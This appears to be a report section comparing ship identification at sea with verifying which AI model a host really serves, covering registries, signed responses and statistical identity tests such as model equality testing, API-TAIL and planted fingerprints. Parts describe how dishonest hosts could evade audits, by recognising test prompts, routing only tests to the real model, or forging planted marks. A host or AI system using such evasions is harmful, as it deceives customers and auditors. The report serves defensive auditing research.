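| Field | Example | EU high-risk database | EU model documents | China's filing |
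|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Northlight | Provider of the system, who may not have developed the model | Implied | Company that filed |
| Developer's public key, for checking signatures | Northlight's key | No | No | No |
| Permanent number | NL-0412 | Traceable reference | No | Filing number |
| Version and date | Heron 2, 1 September 2026 | No | Release date | Filing date |
| Hash of the original weights | 64 characters | No | No | No |
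| Precision, and hash of the converted copy | 8-bit, 64 characters | No | No | No |
| Serving software | Name and version | No | Relevant software versions | No |
| System prompt, filters and tools | Hash of the prompt, list of filters and tools | Brief account of how the system works | How the model connects to other software | Moderation details and blocked keywords |
| Host and deployment | Portway, deployment 7 | Countries, and entries by public bodies | Methods of distribution | Registered apps |
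| Reference answers | Answers to 500 test prompts | No | Test results, if the model has systemic risk | Test questions and accounts |
| Past changes | Dated list | Current details only | No | Changes to filed details |

Existing systems record the name of the responsible company best and the version and configuration worst. Most of what they collect about version and configuration is confidential. A customer in China could confirm that Northlight had filed a service called Heron 2, but not that Portway was running the September version.

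The full entry would allow a more thorough check. The customer could use Northlight's public key to confirm that Northlight had signed the hash of the original weights. An auditor with those weights could repeat the conversion to 8 bits and confirm the second hash. Portway could commit to its system prompt without revealing it by publishing the prompt's hash, which would change if Portway edited the prompt. Somebody would still have to compare these values with the contents of memory on Portway's machines, or compare the reference answers with Portway's actual ones.

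Neither company could keep the whole entry accurate alone. Northlight knows its original weights but may never learn that Portway has changed a filter, and Portway has no authority to say what counts as Heron 2. Each could sign and update its own part and date every change, much as owners, flag states and classification societies contribute to a ship's record.

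## Broadcast identity: ship transponders and what AI systems say they are

A register is useful only to someone who knows which entry to look up. At sea, the ship's transponder supplies that information. The third premise of the maritime analogy is that an AI system can also announce its identity while in use. AI services do this in several ways, but most are as easy to fake as a transponder signal.

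### What a transponder sends

Engineers originally designed AIS to stop ships from colliding. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024) list two other uses: informing coastal states about ships and their cargoes, and helping shore stations manage traffic.

A large ship under way reports its position every 2 to 10 seconds, depending on its speed and whether it is turning, according to the US Coast Guard's *Types Of Automatic Identification Systems (Per ITU-R M.1371 And IEC Standards)*. At anchor it reports at least every three minutes. It sends its IMO number, name, call sign and dimensions in a separate message every six minutes. The signals travel about 40 nautical miles between ships or to the shore, and satellites pick them up farther out. Anyone with a suitable receiver can read them. The Coast Guard's network of more than 130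 shore stations collects over 120 million messages a day.

The MMSI is the only ship identifier in every position report, so tracking services use it to join separate reports into a voyage. A flag state issues the number, and the first three digits identify that country. AIS has no separate field for the flag, so a ship broadcasts a flag only through those digits. A ship that changes flag therefore gets a new MMSI.

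AIS does not check that a transmitter belongs to the ship whose MMSI it sends. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes the MMSI as a field that the sender can write. This was a reasonable design for avoiding collisions. An officer on watch mainly needs to know where the other ship is and where it is heading, and can check both by radar or by eye. The other crew has little reason to lie, since a collision would endanger them too. But insurers and sanctions investigators now use the same messages to identify ships, and some crews have good reason to lie to them.

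Many transponders restrict who can change the stored MMSI. Boling and colleagues found that these protections vary between manufacturers and are easy to get around, and an operator can also buy extra transponders. Under the revised IMO standards, transponders delivered from 2029 should detect when someone disables them and prevent unauthorised changes. Only the manufacturer's authorised agent should be able to change the IMO number. Each transponder should also broadcast a unique equipment number marked on its casing, which an inspector could compare with the ship's past signals. But ships can keep their older transponders, and the new rules can't stop anyone from transmitting with other equipment.

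### False and missing signals

In January 2025 one vessel used several AIS devices to pose as three ships, according to Lloyd's List's *A wood-panelled world order in a silicon age*. Someone following the signals on a tracking website would normally have seen three ships.

False flags are much more common. The maritime analytics company Windward counted 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags in the first quarter of 2026, 88% of them linked to Western sanctions (Gidron, 2026, *Q1 2026 Risk Report*). Its count was 285 in the previous quarter (Riviera) and 275 in the next (The Maritime Executive, *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*). Windward also estimated that 62% of the roughly 430 tankers in the Iranian oil trade were falsely flagged.

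The number of tankers was fairly steady, but the total for all types of ship kept growing. Windward counted 613 ships in the third quarter, 39% more than in January. The company sells tracking services, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but the IMO's count of 587 in late November is close to Windward's.

A missing signal is harder to interpret than a false one. Ship & Bunker's *Q3 Was the Most Dangerous Quarter for Global Shipping* (2026) reports that more than half of the recorded passages through the Strait of Hormuz in September 2026 were not visible on AIS. Iran attacked 45 merchant ships in the Gulf that quarter, so honest captains had as much reason as smugglers to switch off their transponders. AIS also relies on satellite navigation, so a ship can send a false position through no fault of its crew. Gidron reports that GPS jamming affected more than 1,100 vessels in the first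 quarter.

### Checking the signal against the ship

The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* follows the tanker New Konk, which carried oil for North Korea. In October 2019 New Konk stopped sending its own IMO number and MMSI. In 2020 it sent the MMSI of another tanker, Mouson 328. UN investigators found a satellite image of the ship sending that signal, and the ship's shape and dimensions matched New Konk's. A shipyard later repainted New Konk's red deck green, and the tanker took another name and MMSI.

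In April 2023 New Konk's signal disappeared in the East China Sea. Ten days later the signal reappeared off southern China, but satellite images showed that the tanker had stayed where it was. In July a satellite photographed the tanker transferring oil to another ship, which took the oil to North Korea. New Konk's IMO number appeared on AIS again in June 2025, almost certainly because a different ship was using it.

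Satellites can also find ships that send no signal. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared satellite images of the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 with ships' AIS positions, using machine learning to find vessels in the images and separate fishing boats from other ships. Public tracking data did not include 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels or 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessel activity. Many of these vessels were probably breaking no rule, because many fishing boats do not have to carry AIS.

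A radar image shows a ship's position and rough size, even at night or through cloud, but not its name. It can therefore contradict a broadcast more easily than confirm it. If there is no ship at the reported position, the broadcast is false, but a ship of the right length may be either the one named or a similar ship using the same name.

Abdul Razak and colleagues tested a different check that uses the radio signal itself. Small imperfections in each transmitter's electronics slightly distort its signal, and the crew cannot remove the distortion by editing the message. The team recorded ships in the Bosphorus over 13 days and trained a neural network on the first session to recognise individual transmitters. They tested it on traffic from at least ten days later, combining evidence from 50 transmissions at a time. The network detected 88.8% of unknown transmitters and wrongly flagged 5.3%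 of known ones as unknown.

Those results are good, but as with the wartime challenges, most alarms would be false if impostors were rare. With 5 unknown transmitters per 1,000 ships, the system would catch about four of them and wrongly flag about 53 other ships. The fingerprints also drift, and without an adjustment based on more recent traffic, the false alarm rate would have been 20.9%.

The team also tested a harder case, in which a transmitter the system already recognized broadcast the identity of another known ship. Checking only whether the transmitter was familiar did no better than chance, because the impostors' transmitters were familiar too. Comparing the transmitter with that of the named ship raised the probability that a randomly chosen impostor looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest ship from 0.500 to 0.991. A check on an AI model has to make the same comparison,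 because the customer wants to know whether the host is running the model it named, not just some well-known model.

A radio fingerprint identifies the transmitter rather than the ship. If a crew moved their transponder to another ship, the fingerprint would go with it.

### Proposals to sign AIS messages

A digital signature would let receivers check who sent a message. The sender signs the message with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. *Securing the Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2021) proposed digital signatures for AIS and warned that a single transmitter could send thousands of false messages a minute.

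An AIS position report contains 168 bits, and the signature in the British design adds another 512. The designers first put the signature in a second AIS message, but doing this for every report added too much traffic. They now send it on separate channels belonging to the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), AIS's planned successor. Older receivers can still read the original message and ignore the signature.

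The lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland tested the system near the port of Felixstowe in September 2024, as *Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026) describes:

1. A shore station broadcast a virtual navigation mark, which exists only on ships' screens. It told ships to pass to the north.
2. The station then sent a signature covering the message and the time of its transmission. The time stops an attacker from recording a signed message and sending it again later.
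3. The researchers, acting as attackers, sent an unsigned copy that told ships to pass to the south.
4. The test ship's ordinary equipment accepted the false message and changed the mark on its display. The researchers' receiver rejected it and kept the correct mark.

The researchers started with virtual marks because a crew cannot check them by eye or radar. They did not test whether a signature could establish a ship's identity.

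*A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* (2025) suggests a method with less overhead for busy coastal areas. The shore station adds a short code to each message, computed with a key it has not yet revealed. It publishes the key a little later, and receivers use it to check the messages they have stored. Receivers no longer accept new messages that use the key once it is published, so a forger can't use it to fake them.

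Adoption has been slow. In December 2022 IALA, the international body for marine aids to navigation, recommended working towards authenticating all the data in its field. In 2025 an IMO sub-committee finalised draft rules for introducing VDES on ships from January 2028, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communications, Search and Rescue*. VDES can carry signatures, but no authentication system for it had been chosen when the British researchers described their trial.

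If every ship signed its reports, stealing another ship's MMSI would be much harder. Signatures could also expose false flags, if only genuine flag states could issue keys and receivers treated unsigned reports as suspicious. Signing would do less to prevent identity laundering. Whoever registered Talent Ace, the nonexistent ship that received a real IMO number, could probably have used the same false documents to get a real key. A crew with a valid key could also sign a false position.

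### Asking a model its name

The weakest AI counterpart to a transponder is the model's own answer when a user asks what it is. A language model cannot normally look up its own file name or version, so it answers by predicting likely text from its training and the instructions it has received. Developers often train a model to give the right name, or they put the name in the system prompt. Without either, the model may name another assistant that appears often in its training data.

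When DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, came out in December 2024, it often called itself ChatGPT. TechCrunch suggested that its training data might have included text generated by ChatGPT. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested 27 models and found that seven were confused about their identity. They compared the models' outputs to check whether the confused models were copies of others, and concluded that the confusion came from made-up answers, not copying.

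A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a host has substituted a model. A right answer is also weak evidence that it hasn't, because the host can supply the name in a hidden instruction, as Cai and colleagues showed. Kormoran's crew knew their ship's real name when they gave a false one, but a model may have no reliable information about its own.

### The model name in the response

A hosted model's API response usually includes a field with the model's name, which can be more specific than the name in the request. For example, if a customer requests "gpt-4o" from OpenAI's API, the field gives the name of a dated snapshot.

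The host's software, not the model, fills in this field. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, has a setting for the name to report. A company might use it to give a model a shorter name or to keep its customers' programs working after a change of supplier. But it also makes the name a field that the operator can write, like the MMSI. A reseller that passes requests along can rewrite the name too.

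The model-name field is still useful when the host is honest. If a service switches to an older model for certain requests and reports the change, a customer's software can record it automatically. The field is less useful for catching a host's mistakes. For example, a correct model name would not have revealed Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025, because the wrong servers were meant for the same model.

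AIS has a big advantage over a model-name field because it is public. Every receiver within range gets the same message, and outsiders can compare it with satellite images years later. A host sends the model name only to the customer who made the request, so it could serve the real model to one customer and a cheaper one to another, and neither would see the other's results.

Hosts could publish a dated, signed list of the models and configurations they run. Web browsers already rely on a similar system, Certificate Transparency, in which public logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A host's list would give every customer the same claim to check, though it wouldn't show which model answered a particular request.

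### Credentials for AI agents

Developers have put more effort into identifying AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or making payments. Website operators need to know whom they are dealing with when an agent visits. Kech (2026) reports in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* that automated traffic made up 53% of web activity in 2025.

An AI agent can identify itself by signing its web requests. In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a standard for signing web requests, and OpenAI uses it for ChatGPT's agent. A website can look up OpenAI's public key and confirm that a request came from OpenAI's service, but the signature doesn't show which model made the request. Signing is also optional, so an unsigned request could come from a person, a harmless program or an impostor.

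The Agent Name Service would help people and programs find an AI agent and check whom it represents. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, announced plans in June 2026 to launch the service, according to Digital Identity NZ's *Why AI agents need trusted identity infrastructure*. The service builds on the domain name system, which links web addresses to servers. It also supports the Legal Entity Identifier, a unique code that regulators in more than 100 jurisdictions already use to identify companies and other organisations.

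Kech runs the foundation behind that identifier, which also has a digital version that software can verify. In a prototype called Agent-Anchor, a customer talking to a company's AI agent could confirm during the call that the agent belonged to that company. Kech treats the identity of the underlying model as a separate problem, on which research is advancing but has not reached production. The identifier is closer to the IMO's company number than to its ship number, because it shows who is responsible for an agent and stays the same if the company changes the model.

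*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF, ties identity to hardware instead. An agent proves that it has access to a security chip whose key nobody can copy. Each chip can support only one identity within a given part of the registry, so creating a thousand false identities there would require a thousand chips. Agents without such a chip could still register, but at a lower level of trust. The registry would never reassign an identity, and a bad reputation would stay with it permanently.

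This would address a weakness of software identities, which are very easy to replace. But Drake wants a robot's identity to survive software updates and hardware repairs, so the identity couldn't show which software version is running. The proposal is one person's draft, not an adopted standard, and this version was due to expire in October 2026.

In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, also published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they can do. The paper focuses on applying existing identity standards to agents, which would help a company find out which agent used its data and who authorised it. Showing a customer which weights produced an answer is a different problem.

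### What a valid signature proves

Suppose that Portway, the host in the earlier example, signs every answer it sells from Northlight's model Heron 2. For each request, its software computes

σ = Sign(k, H(x, y, m, t))

Here x is the request, y the answer, m the name of the model, t the time, H a hash function, k Portway's private key and σ the resulting signature. The customer checks σ with Portway's public key. If it is valid, someone with Portway's private key signed exactly that combination of request, answer, model name and time.

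The calculation doesn't use the model's weights. Portway supplies the name m, and the signature is valid whether or not the name is true. The table shows the result in several situations.

| What happened | Signature | Claim about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Portway ran Heron 2 | Valid | True |
| Portway ran a cheaper model to save money | Valid | False |
| A bug sent the request to the wrong model | Valid | False |
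| A thief signed with Portway's stolen key | Valid | Unknown |
| An outsider posed as Portway without its key | Invalid | Unknown |
| Someone changed the answer after Portway signed it | Invalid | Unknown |

Replacing the model's name with a hash of its weights would not help, because Portway could copy the hash that Northlight publishes. An honest company could also unknowingly sign a false claim if its supplier had sent it the wrong model.

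The signature is more useful if it comes from a company that has no reason to cheat. Suppose Northlight kept the weights private, ran Heron 2 itself and signed each answer. A reseller could then pass on the signed answers but could not forge them. If it used a cheaper model for some requests, those answers would have no valid signature. This could expose many of the unofficial services that Zhang and colleagues studied, as long as customers checked every answer and each signature covered both the request and the answer. If it covered only the answer, a reseller could attach a genuine answer to a different question.

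This arrangement still relies on Northlight to run the model it names. It also doesn't work when Portway runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because Northlight never receives the request and can't know which model produced the answer.

Even a signature from Portway has some value, because Portway could not easily deny a statement signed with its own key unless someone had stolen the key. A shipowner, by contrast, can claim that another vessel was using their ship's MMSI, and this is sometimes true. A customer who later found good evidence of substitution could use the signed statements to show what Portway had promised, and for which requests. The customer would still have to get that evidence by testing the answers or through attestation by a chip in Portway's machine.

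## Testing a model's identity from its answers

A customer who doubts a host's signed statement can send the host prompts and study the replies. This is meant to provide the independent check called for in the maritime analogy, but the host supplies all the replies. The test works only if another model's replies would be detectably different.

### Two hypotheses about a host

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt in many ways. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the declared model answers prompt x with text y, and Q(y | x) the probability that the service does. Cai and colleagues state the auditor's problem as a choice between two hypotheses:

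H₀: Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x in the workload

H₁: Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x) for some prompts x

Under H₀, the host is honest, meaning that it deploys exactly the model it promised. This is stricter than the contract definition from Zhou and colleagues, which allows a distance of up to ε between the promised and deployed models.

One answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it, because either model could usually have produced it. The auditor has to collect many answers and still accept some risk of accusing an honest host (a false alarm) or clearing a dishonest one (a miss). A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Auditors usually fix the false alarm rate first, often at 5% or 1%, and then look for the test with the most power.

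### Comparing two sets of answers

In a two-sample test, the auditor gathers one set of answers from a trusted source, such as a private copy of the weights, and another from the host. A common measure of the difference between them is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the trusted source, z and z′ are two from the host, k measures how alike two answers are, and E means the average. The first two terms measure how alike the answers are within each set, and the last measures how alike they are across the sets. If both sets come from the same model, the expected result is zero.

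The simplest choice of k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this version to identify models by the tools they choose to call. Suppose an auditor asks for a coin toss, and the real model says "heads" 80% of the time while the host's model says it 60% of the time. Two answers from the real model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two from the host match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One from each match with probability 0.8×0.6 + 0.2×0.4 = 0.56. So

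MMD = 0.68 + 0.52 − 2×0.56 = 0.08

The auditor has only samples, which differ a little even when the models are identical. To allow for this, the auditor can pool all the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the MMD each time. If the original split gives a larger value than nearly all the random ones, chance is a poor explanation. With 10 answers from each source, 8 heads against 6 would be unremarkable, since about 63% of random splits differ by at least as much. With 100 answers from each, fewer than 1 in 200 random splits would differ by as much as 80 heads against 60.

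### Model Equality Testing

Longer answers almost never match exactly, so a match-or-no-match score is of little use for them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compared answers position by position and counted the places where they had the same token or character. They asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, with an average of 10 answers per snippet. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the median power against quantised and watermarked models was 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that makes text traceable.)

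The test could also detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. It detected every switch between unrelated models, but its power fell to about 75% when the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was substituted for the 70-billion-parameter version. The British had a more severe form of this problem in telling Doggerbank from its sister ships.

In summer 2024 the team tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint passed if its answers fitted either the full-precision weights or a 16-bit copy, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

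A company could fail because it had quantised the weights, added a watermark or handled a sampling setting incorrectly, so a failure did not show that it had used a different model. But some gaps were large. The answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B were about as far from the published model's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that changed the answers. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper declares as a conflict of interest.

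### What defeats these tests

Cai and colleagues tried this kind of test and others against a host that wants to avoid detection, and some of their results were much worse.

Quantised copies were hard to detect. The team trained text classifiers to distinguish original models from 8-bit copies, but they were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy for the same kind of classifier on unrelated models. The MMD test also did badly on smaller models, with power below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit copy. Gao and colleagues had found quantised copies much easier to detect, so the result seems to depend heavily on the details of the test.

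Detection was even harder when only some of the answers came from the 8-bit copy. At 20%, the MMD test flagged the host about as often as it would flag an honest one.

Public benchmarks and questions such as "What model are you?" are of little use if a host sends only test requests to the real model, because they are easy to recognise. An auditor can make tests harder to recognise by using private prompts that resemble ordinary traffic.

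Finally, a host can withhold information. If it doesn't disclose its temperature, the setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words, it can blame poor answers on a high temperature. The probability of each token is much stronger evidence than text alone, but 4 of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 didn't return probabilities, and any of the others could stop.

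Asking for the most likely answer every time should remove the randomness, but it does not solve the problem either. The team sent 100 prompts to several hosts with this setting, and none of the answers exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. Different chips and software cause tiny numerical differences that can change a word, and one changed word alters everything after it.

### The arithmetic of partial substitution

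Suppose that a host sends a random 10% of requests to a cheaper model. The chance that n requests include at least one substituted answer is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

For 29 requests, the probability that at least one answer came from a substituted model is 1 − 0.047, or about 95%. The customer still can't tell which answer that is, or whether there is one at all.

What matters is how often a substituted answer looks wrong. Suppose that 30% of them contain something that the real model would very rarely write, and that 1% of genuine answers look equally odd by chance. In 200 answers, an honest host would produce 2 odd ones on average. A host that substitutes 10% of its answers would produce

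200 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 7.8

If the auditor fails any host with six or more odd answers out of 200, the test fails about 1.6% of honest hosts and catches about 80% of cheating ones. If a cheating host cuts its substitution rate to 5%, the test catches it only about 37% of the time. These figures are made up, but they show why an auditor should count odd answers instead of reacting to the first one, since an honest host has an 87% chance of giving at least one.

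Better prompts reduce the number of requests a test needs. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked 17 commercial and open models on OpenRouter for random numbers and strings. Language models are bad at randomness, and each is biased in its own way, such as towards certain digits. The table compares their results with the number of requests needed just to receive an answer from a substituted model.

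| Share of answers substituted | Requests for a 95% chance of receiving a substituted answer | Requests needed to detect substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 64 |
| 10% | 29 | about 32 |
| 20% | 14 | about 16 |
| 40% | 6 | about 8 |

The last column gives the number of requests at which the test, for a typical pair of models, ranked a cheating host as more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time. It is only slightly higher than the column before it, so a substituted random string must usually have been easy to spot. When a host substituted 30% of answers, a stricter version of the test, with a fixed threshold and 80 requests, caught it 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. That result excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, many of them close relatives, which the team had judged too difficult. For such pairs, halving the share of substituted answers roughly quadruples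 the number of requests needed.

All of this assumes the host substitutes models at random. A host that switches models only at busy times could pass a test run at a quiet time, so an auditor should spread the requests over days. A run of requests for random strings might also attract the host's attention.

### API-TAIL

In October 2026 a team at TokenRhythm Technologies published a test that uses ordinary prompts and allows for honest differences between hosts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the observation that an unusual setting, such as a high temperature, shifts all of a host's answers, while partial substitution produces a few answers that stand out from the rest. Their test works as follows:

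1. The auditor sends 200 prompts, drawn from real conversations, coding and mathematics in English and Chinese, and gets one answer to each.
2. The auditor runs a private copy of the declared model and calculates how surprising it finds each answer.
3. The auditor adjusts the temperature of the private copy until the 200 answers are, on average, as surprising as they should be. This cancels much of the effect of the host's settings.
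4. The auditor counts the answers that are still very surprising. The host fails if there are too many.

The score for each answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

The sums run over the tokens in the answer. For each token, the surprise sₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise under the model's probabilities for the possible tokens at that point. Dividing by the square root puts short and long answers on a similar scale. An answer counts as very surprising if z is above 3.

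The team ran the declared model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, which varied in temperature, precision, system prompt and repetition penalty. They then set the limit so that no more than about 5% of honest audits would fail under any of them. The limit was between five and eight very surprising answers out of 200.

The team collected 143,955 answers through OpenRouter. The 26 ordinary honest endpoints served one of two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. The false alarm rate was below 1% on most of these endpoints and never above 6.9%. The team could not inspect the hosts' systems, so it counted an endpoint as honest if the host's documentation and a short check of its settings gave no reason for doubt.

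The table shows how often the test caught a host that substituted 10% of its answers. The short answers had at most 30 tokens and fixed settings. The long answers had up to 400 tokens and the host's default settings.

| Declared model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
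| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative that uses only part of its weights for each token | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an independent host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a relative that uses only part of its weights for each token | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
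| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test's power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. The three weaker results all involved the previous release of the same model. With 400 requests, power in the two weaker settings with short answers rose to 62% and 71%. For long answers from the developer's own platform, power was still at most 7%, even when the host substituted a quarter of the answers. The test detected long answers from the same model much more often when they came from an independent host, so detection depends on how a host serves the substitute as well as on which model it is.

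Mei and colleagues simulated these cheats by mixing real answers from the substitutes with answers they had generated on their own copy of the declared model. A real host might mix models less randomly.

Mei and colleagues also tried two older tests under the same rules, the MMD test and a rank-based test described in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). The rank-based test takes one answer from the host and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then ranks the host's answer among them by probability. If the host is honest, every rank is equally likely. Once they had set the limits wide enough to accept all the honest configurations, neither test caught any of the main substitutes at 10%. The rules may have favoured the new test, which its designers built for this situation. Still, the older tests had performed well earlier partly because they compared a host with only one or two ideal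 versions of the model.

API-TAIL's 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, and scoring the answers took two to eight minutes on one GPU. But the auditor needs the declared model's weights.

### Surveys of gateways and resellers

Many customers reach models through intermediaries. By October 2026 the aggregator OpenRouter was handling about 164 trillion tokens a week, up from 12 billion in February 2024, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). OpenRouter discloses which host receives a request, but other intermediaries do not.

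*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 commercial gateways without naming them. The researchers asked each model 55 questions five times and required it to set out its reasoning in a fixed format. Software trained on answers from the developers' own APIs then predicted whether each answer came from the named model, using features such as the number of reasoning steps and whether the final answer was right.

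The software recognised 97% of GPT-5's answers on OpenAI's own API. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 89% and 97% of answers at five and between 13% and 71% at the other four. The 13% figure is hard to explain without a different model, but 71% does not mean that the gateway substituted 29% of the answers, because the gateway might have shortened the prompts or changed a setting. The team also checked the bills for GPT-4o and found that one gateway charged 63% more than its published prices and reported usage implied.

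The shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues surveyed did worse, with 11 of the 24 endpoints failing an identity check. The check sends a model specially chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers match most closely. The models that two services offered as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with only 9 billion parameters. When the team tried the check on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so errors are unlikely to account for most of the 11 failures. The MMD test had a similar false alarm rate but missed about 19% of substitutions.

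Passing the identity check did not guarantee normal behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, even though it did much worse there on the medical exam. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model but cut its reasoning budget to save money. Conversely, an auditor who relied on one benchmark could easily miss a switch to another model. One service's GPT-4o mini most closely matched the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, which scored within two points of the real GPT-4o mini on a set of difficult science questions but 11 points lower on competition mathematics.

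The study found no link between higher prices and better service, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest effect. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the study appeared. Because these services can change suppliers without notice, Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests.

### Planted fingerprints and secret call signs

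All of these tests rely on differences that arise by accident. A developer can also make a model identifiable on purpose, for example by training it to give a particular strange answer to a secret prompt. A customer who knew the prompt could send it to the host and check the reply.

A secret prompt with a planted answer closely resembles the Admiralty's secret call signs and has a similar weakness. A host sees every prompt and answer, so it could recognise a secret prompt if it were reused and return the expected answer whatever model it was running. The developer would need many secret prompts and should use each only once. A fine-tuned copy may also keep the planted answer, so a correct answer is better evidence of a model's origin than of its exact version.

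*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, also from October 2026, spreads the secret over many words instead. The method, called SUMMARK, uses the short summary of its reasoning that a model may show alongside an answer:

1. With the provider's cooperation, an auditor secretly chooses about 30% of the vocabulary for each model.
2. The auditor trains a small set of extra weights that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries.
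3. Later, the auditor counts the secret words in a summary and compares the count with the normal range for the declared model.

Suppose ordinary 100-word summaries contain about 30 of the secret words, give or take 5. A summary containing 50 would be very unlikely to come from an unmarked model. The test needs no special prompt, so the host can't tell when it is being tested. Planting the secret in the summary also leaves the answer itself almost unaffected.

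At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test caught 99.9% of substitutions in mathematics, 97.5% in general questions and 100% in coding. These results are for single summaries, so a planted mark can expose a single substituted answer, which ordinary text usually can't. But the main experiments used only four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

A host could still get around the test. When the researchers translated the summaries into another language and back, the average detection rate fell to 79%. They also tried to forge the mark by training a different model on the declared model's summaries, and in the worst case the test accepted 63% of these forgeries. A simpler forgery based on word counts succeeded about 4% of the time on average. Unlike the Admiralty's signs, which leaked all at once, this secret leaks gradually as the host collects more text.

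The test also covers only the summary, so a host could use the declared model for the summaries and a cheaper one for the answers, unless something shows that both came from the same model. The provider has to install the extra weights, so the method suits audits that the provider has agreed to, and a customer can't use it on an uncooperative reseller.

### Honest hosts that fail

Honest hosts of the same model often give measurably different answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared hosts of one open-weight model on OpenRouter and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. They attributed this to differences in precision and low-level software. Almost every host would therefore fail a test that only checks whether two hosts differ, much as many honest ships failed the secret challenge before Check-mate.

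Mei and colleagues found that a test could wrongly flag a model served by its own developer. The developer of Qwen3.8-27B appears to apply a penalty that discourages the model from repeating itself. When the team left such penalties out of the list of acceptable configurations, the false alarm rate on short answers from the developer's endpoint rose from 3.5% to 27%.

A failed audit can reveal a change in how a model is deployed without being evidence of cheating. One host that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Repeating an audit helps identify failures caused by chance, because an honest host that fails 6.9% of the time would fail twice in a row only about 0.5% of the time. But the host with the added prompt would fail two long-answer audits about 98% of the time, so the auditor would have to ask what it had changed.

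An auditor who accepts more configurations will raise fewer false alarms but will find real changes harder to detect. Every host that used 4-bit weights passed nearly all of its short-answer audits. On long answers from Gemma, hosts with 4-bit weights failed between 2% and 53% of audits, though some of them also ignored the temperature setting or added a prompt. Before running the test, the auditor has to decide whether a 4-bit copy counts as the same model and should pass. Mei and colleagues counted some 8-bit and 4-bit copies as acceptable.

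### Models with private weights

If the developer keeps the weights private, an outside auditor can't calculate how likely the real model would be to give a particular answer. Auditors usually compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API instead, as Lin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did. This works only while the developer's API stays the same. If the developer updates the model between the two sets of requests, an honest reseller may appear to have changed it.

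Published reference answers would be of limited use, because a dishonest host could read them too and send those prompts to the real model. The developer could instead keep the prompts secret or score answers that customers send in. In the earlier example, a customer of Portway could send 200 prompts and answers to Northlight, which has the weights of Heron 2 and so could run API-TAIL. This would be like a captain asking London about a ship. Northlight would not have to reveal its weights, but the customer would have to be willing to show it the answers.

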